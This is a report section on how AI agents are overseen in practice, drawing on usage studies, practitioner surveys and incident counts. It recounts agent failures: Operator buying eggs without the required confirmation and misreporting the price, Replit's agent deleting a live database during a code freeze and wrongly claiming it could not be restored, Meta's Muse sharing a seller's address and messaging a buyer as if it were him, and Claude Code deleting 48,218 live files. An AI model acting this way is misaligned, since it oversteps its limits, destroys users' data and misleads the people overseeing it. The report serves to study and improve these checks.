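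### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code and nearly a million separate tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. It appeared in February, before auto mode. To protect privacy, a Claude model sorted the records and no researcher read them.

The study divides sessions into turns, each of which begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Questions and interruptions both became more frequent as tasks became more complex, but questions increased faster. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a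 software company's summary of the study, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

Anthropic also lists the most common reasons on each side.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
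| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Only some of these stops resemble an uncertainty gate. An agent without a password has to stop however sure it is of its plan, and an agent may ask for approval only because a rule requires it. Stopping to clarify a vague request or to let the user choose between approaches is more like an uncertainty gate, because the agent lacks information that the user has. None of the common reasons for stopping concerns a third person, such as the colleague on the joint booking, although rarer reasons may.

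A high rate of questions doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. Suppose 10 turns in 100 need a question, and two agents each ask in 16 turns, but one catches all 10 and the other only two. We can't tell them apart from the records because nobody has labelled the turns that needed a question. AgentAbstain's paired tasks supply such a label, but only for simulated work. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

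The increase with complexity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because complex tasks probably take more steps. An agent with no sense of its own uncertainty that paused to ask at random on 1% of its steps would ask in about 8% of eight-step turns and 17% of eighteen-step turns.

When a user interrupts to correct an agent or supply missing context, the agent may have needed to ask earlier. But interruptions reveal only the mistakes that someone noticed while watching. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users let over 40% of sessions run without approving anything, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic thinks that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

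Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, since a model that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections even if it is no better at recognizing when to ask. Staff may also have learned to write clearer requests, chosen different tasks or paid less attention. The doubling also depends on Claude's judgement of which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

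The tool calls from customers' agents cover a wider range of work, though nearly half were in software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they did not. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. If such calls occurred at random, a run of 50 calls would have a one-in-three chance of containing at least one.

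A run recorded as a success can also include unsafe behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 6,560 runs in which 66% both completed the task and showed a predefined sign of unsafe behaviour. It adds that this is not an incident rate for real use, but it does show how little one can tell about safety from task completion alone.

Outside researchers have since gained some access to Anthropic's records, and *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three projects that used it. In one, a Stanford group studied about 250,000 chat conversations and found that over half involved consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted.

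These projects also depend on a model to sort conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation, with no option to answer "none", will report one every time. A study of needless questions or missed risks could overcount them in the same way.

### What teams build around their agents

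Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The main results come from the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in production or pilot use. Sixty of these respondents answered a question about autonomy. Of those, 68% said their agent took at most about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

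Of the 31 respondents who said how they check their agents' work, 74% named human review, 52% a judging model and 42% fixed rules. Many used more than one method. With so few answers, the true share using rules could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%, even if the sample was random. The question also covered testing during development and review of finished output, so the 42% doesn't measure how many teams check each action before it runs.

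The interviews include one example of a working uncertainty gate. Some teams have a judging model give each response a confidence score, send the low-scoring ones to experts, and have people review a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The operator can use the random sample to estimate how many bad responses the gate lets through. Pan and colleagues don't report what reviewers found in these samples.

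Most of the protection comes from limiting what an agent can do. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the systems. Others write only to a sandbox, where fixed rules check their work before it goes further. One team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Just over half of the deployed agents served a company's own employees, and several teams said they start with employees because mistakes do less damage and experts are close by.

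Few of these teams could measure their agents' reliability. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Coding teams can run software tests within minutes, but the insurance team learns of some mistakes only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

Respondents most often ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. Human review partly explains how their agents still reached production. Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works unattended and fails unpredictably.

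Pan and colleagues set out to study successful deployments, and they recruited partly through their own contacts and through events for people who build agents. Their sample therefore largely leaves out teams that gave up on an agent. If abandoned agents had the same checks, the checks may not be what made the others succeed.

A smaller study suggests that many companies were still cautious in 2026. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) interviewed people at 12 companies and graded their most advanced production use on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Seven were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents did limited jobs such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and a person, a test or another safeguard checked the results before anyone relied on them. Coding tools, however, have been gaining autonomy. In Anthropic's records, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25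 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and auto mode has since removed most approval prompts.

### Four failures and the checks around them

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes what happened in early 2025 when a columnist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, and then reported the price as $19.68. OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before any purchase. The company acknowledged that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

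That wording suggests that the model decided when to ask. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the company also trained the agent to hand control to the user when a task required payment details. This safeguard probably never came into play, because the columnist had already logged in to a delivery service that stored his card. A fixed rule that held every order for approval would have stopped the purchase, provided the software could recognize the order button. Recognizing an order is harder in a browser, where the agent only clicks on things, than with a tool call named "buy". A second model that compared the request to "find" with the agent's attempt to "buy" would probably have flagged the purchase as well.

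The Replit case, from July 2025, involved a stricter instruction. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it not to change any code without permission (*Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, The Register, 2025). *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is meant to change anything.

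Lemkin's prohibition existed only in the conversation, so it worked only if the agent obeyed. A program could have blocked every command that deletes data while the freeze was on, without having to judge anyone's intentions. The agent then made matters worse by telling Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Operators therefore need to establish in advance which actions they can reverse, since the agent's account may be wrong.

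In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer technology, let Meta's personal agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account (Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, 2026).

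Meta says that Muse asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases, according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. Soon after the incident, Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. According to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, which retells an Associated Press report, Muse used permissions it already had. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, and the profile's pickup details contained his address. He had expected Muse to ask before it accepted an offer or sent anyone personal information.

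An uncertainty gate might not have helped, because accepting a reasonable offer and telling the buyer where to come are normal steps in a sale. A privacy check might also have allowed the address, since a buyer who collects an item needs it. Robb had not approved the sale, so the most useful rule would have been to withhold the address until he confirmed the deal. The last message needed a different check, because Muse told a stranger that Robb was there without finding out whether he was.

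Mediafax also reports that in one case Muse offered a price $100 below the minimum a user had set, an error that Meta acknowledged. A fixed rule that compared the offer with the minimum could have prevented it.

The fourth case is less certain because it rests on one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. The developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone, but some folders in the copy were links to the originals. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that when the agent cleared out the copy, it followed those links and deleted 48,218 live files, along with much of the history that could have restored them.

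The agent had written its own cleanup script, with a safeguard for linked folders that missed more deeply nested links, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. A second model shown only the command would have seen a request to run a cleanup script on a test folder. To object, it would have had to read the script and know how the folders were linked. Making the original folder read-only for the agent would have blocked the first deletion, whatever the script contained. The developer admitted to not keeping proper backups.

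### Counting incidents

Cyera, which sells data security products, examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, according to the Russian news outlet RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Of these, 344 concerned companies. Real damage occurred in 137 cases, and agents deleted data in 65 of those. Nearly all the agents had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask before running dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents.

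That estimate assumes that the person would have said no, which the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely did. The count also lacks a comparison group, because Cyera's collection contains only incidents. Even if 90% of the agents in incidents ran without confirmation, this wouldn't suggest that confirmation protects people unless the share were lower among similar agents that caused no incident.

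Princeton CITP proposes a system for reporting agent failures like the one in aviation, where staff file anonymous reports in a standard form. Each report would state which aspect of reliability failed, such as consistency or predictability. These reports would describe incidents better than news stories and deleted posts do. To calculate how often agents fail, however, operators would also have to report how many runs had no incident.

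### Comparisons in live products

None of these usage studies, surveys or incident counts compares similar sessions with and without an uncertainty gate, a policy check or a component for social awareness, so none can measure how these affect reliability. Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may not have been similar. The study of Microsoft engineers measured the adoption of whole coding tools. METR is now analysing about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from the weeks around a model release, and early results suggest that newer models save users more time. But this analysis compares models, so it can't show what the checks around them contribute.

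*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that handles live agent traffic, but it reports errors only from a test set, with 2,000 turns per version. The basic version wrongly blocked 37 turns, and adding a blocklist raised that to 87. An operator could use these figures to choose between versions, but they don't show whether customers' tasks go better with the filter.

Some companies may have better evidence that they haven't published, since teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues already run A/B tests. A company could randomly run sessions with or without a gate and compare the outcomes. It could also start with a gate that only records what it would have stopped. This is safer and reveals many of the false stops and misses, but it doesn't show how the agent would react to being stopped, which can determine whether a gate helps or harms.

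Showing that a check reduces rare failures takes a large trial. Suppose an agent takes a seriously harmful action in one session in 1,000, and a check halves that rate. A company would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic's autonomy study used several times that many. A team with 250 sessions a day would need about a year, and the model would probably change in that time. Reviewers would also have to audit the sessions in both groups, because an agent can leave a system in the wrong state without causing an error or a complaint.
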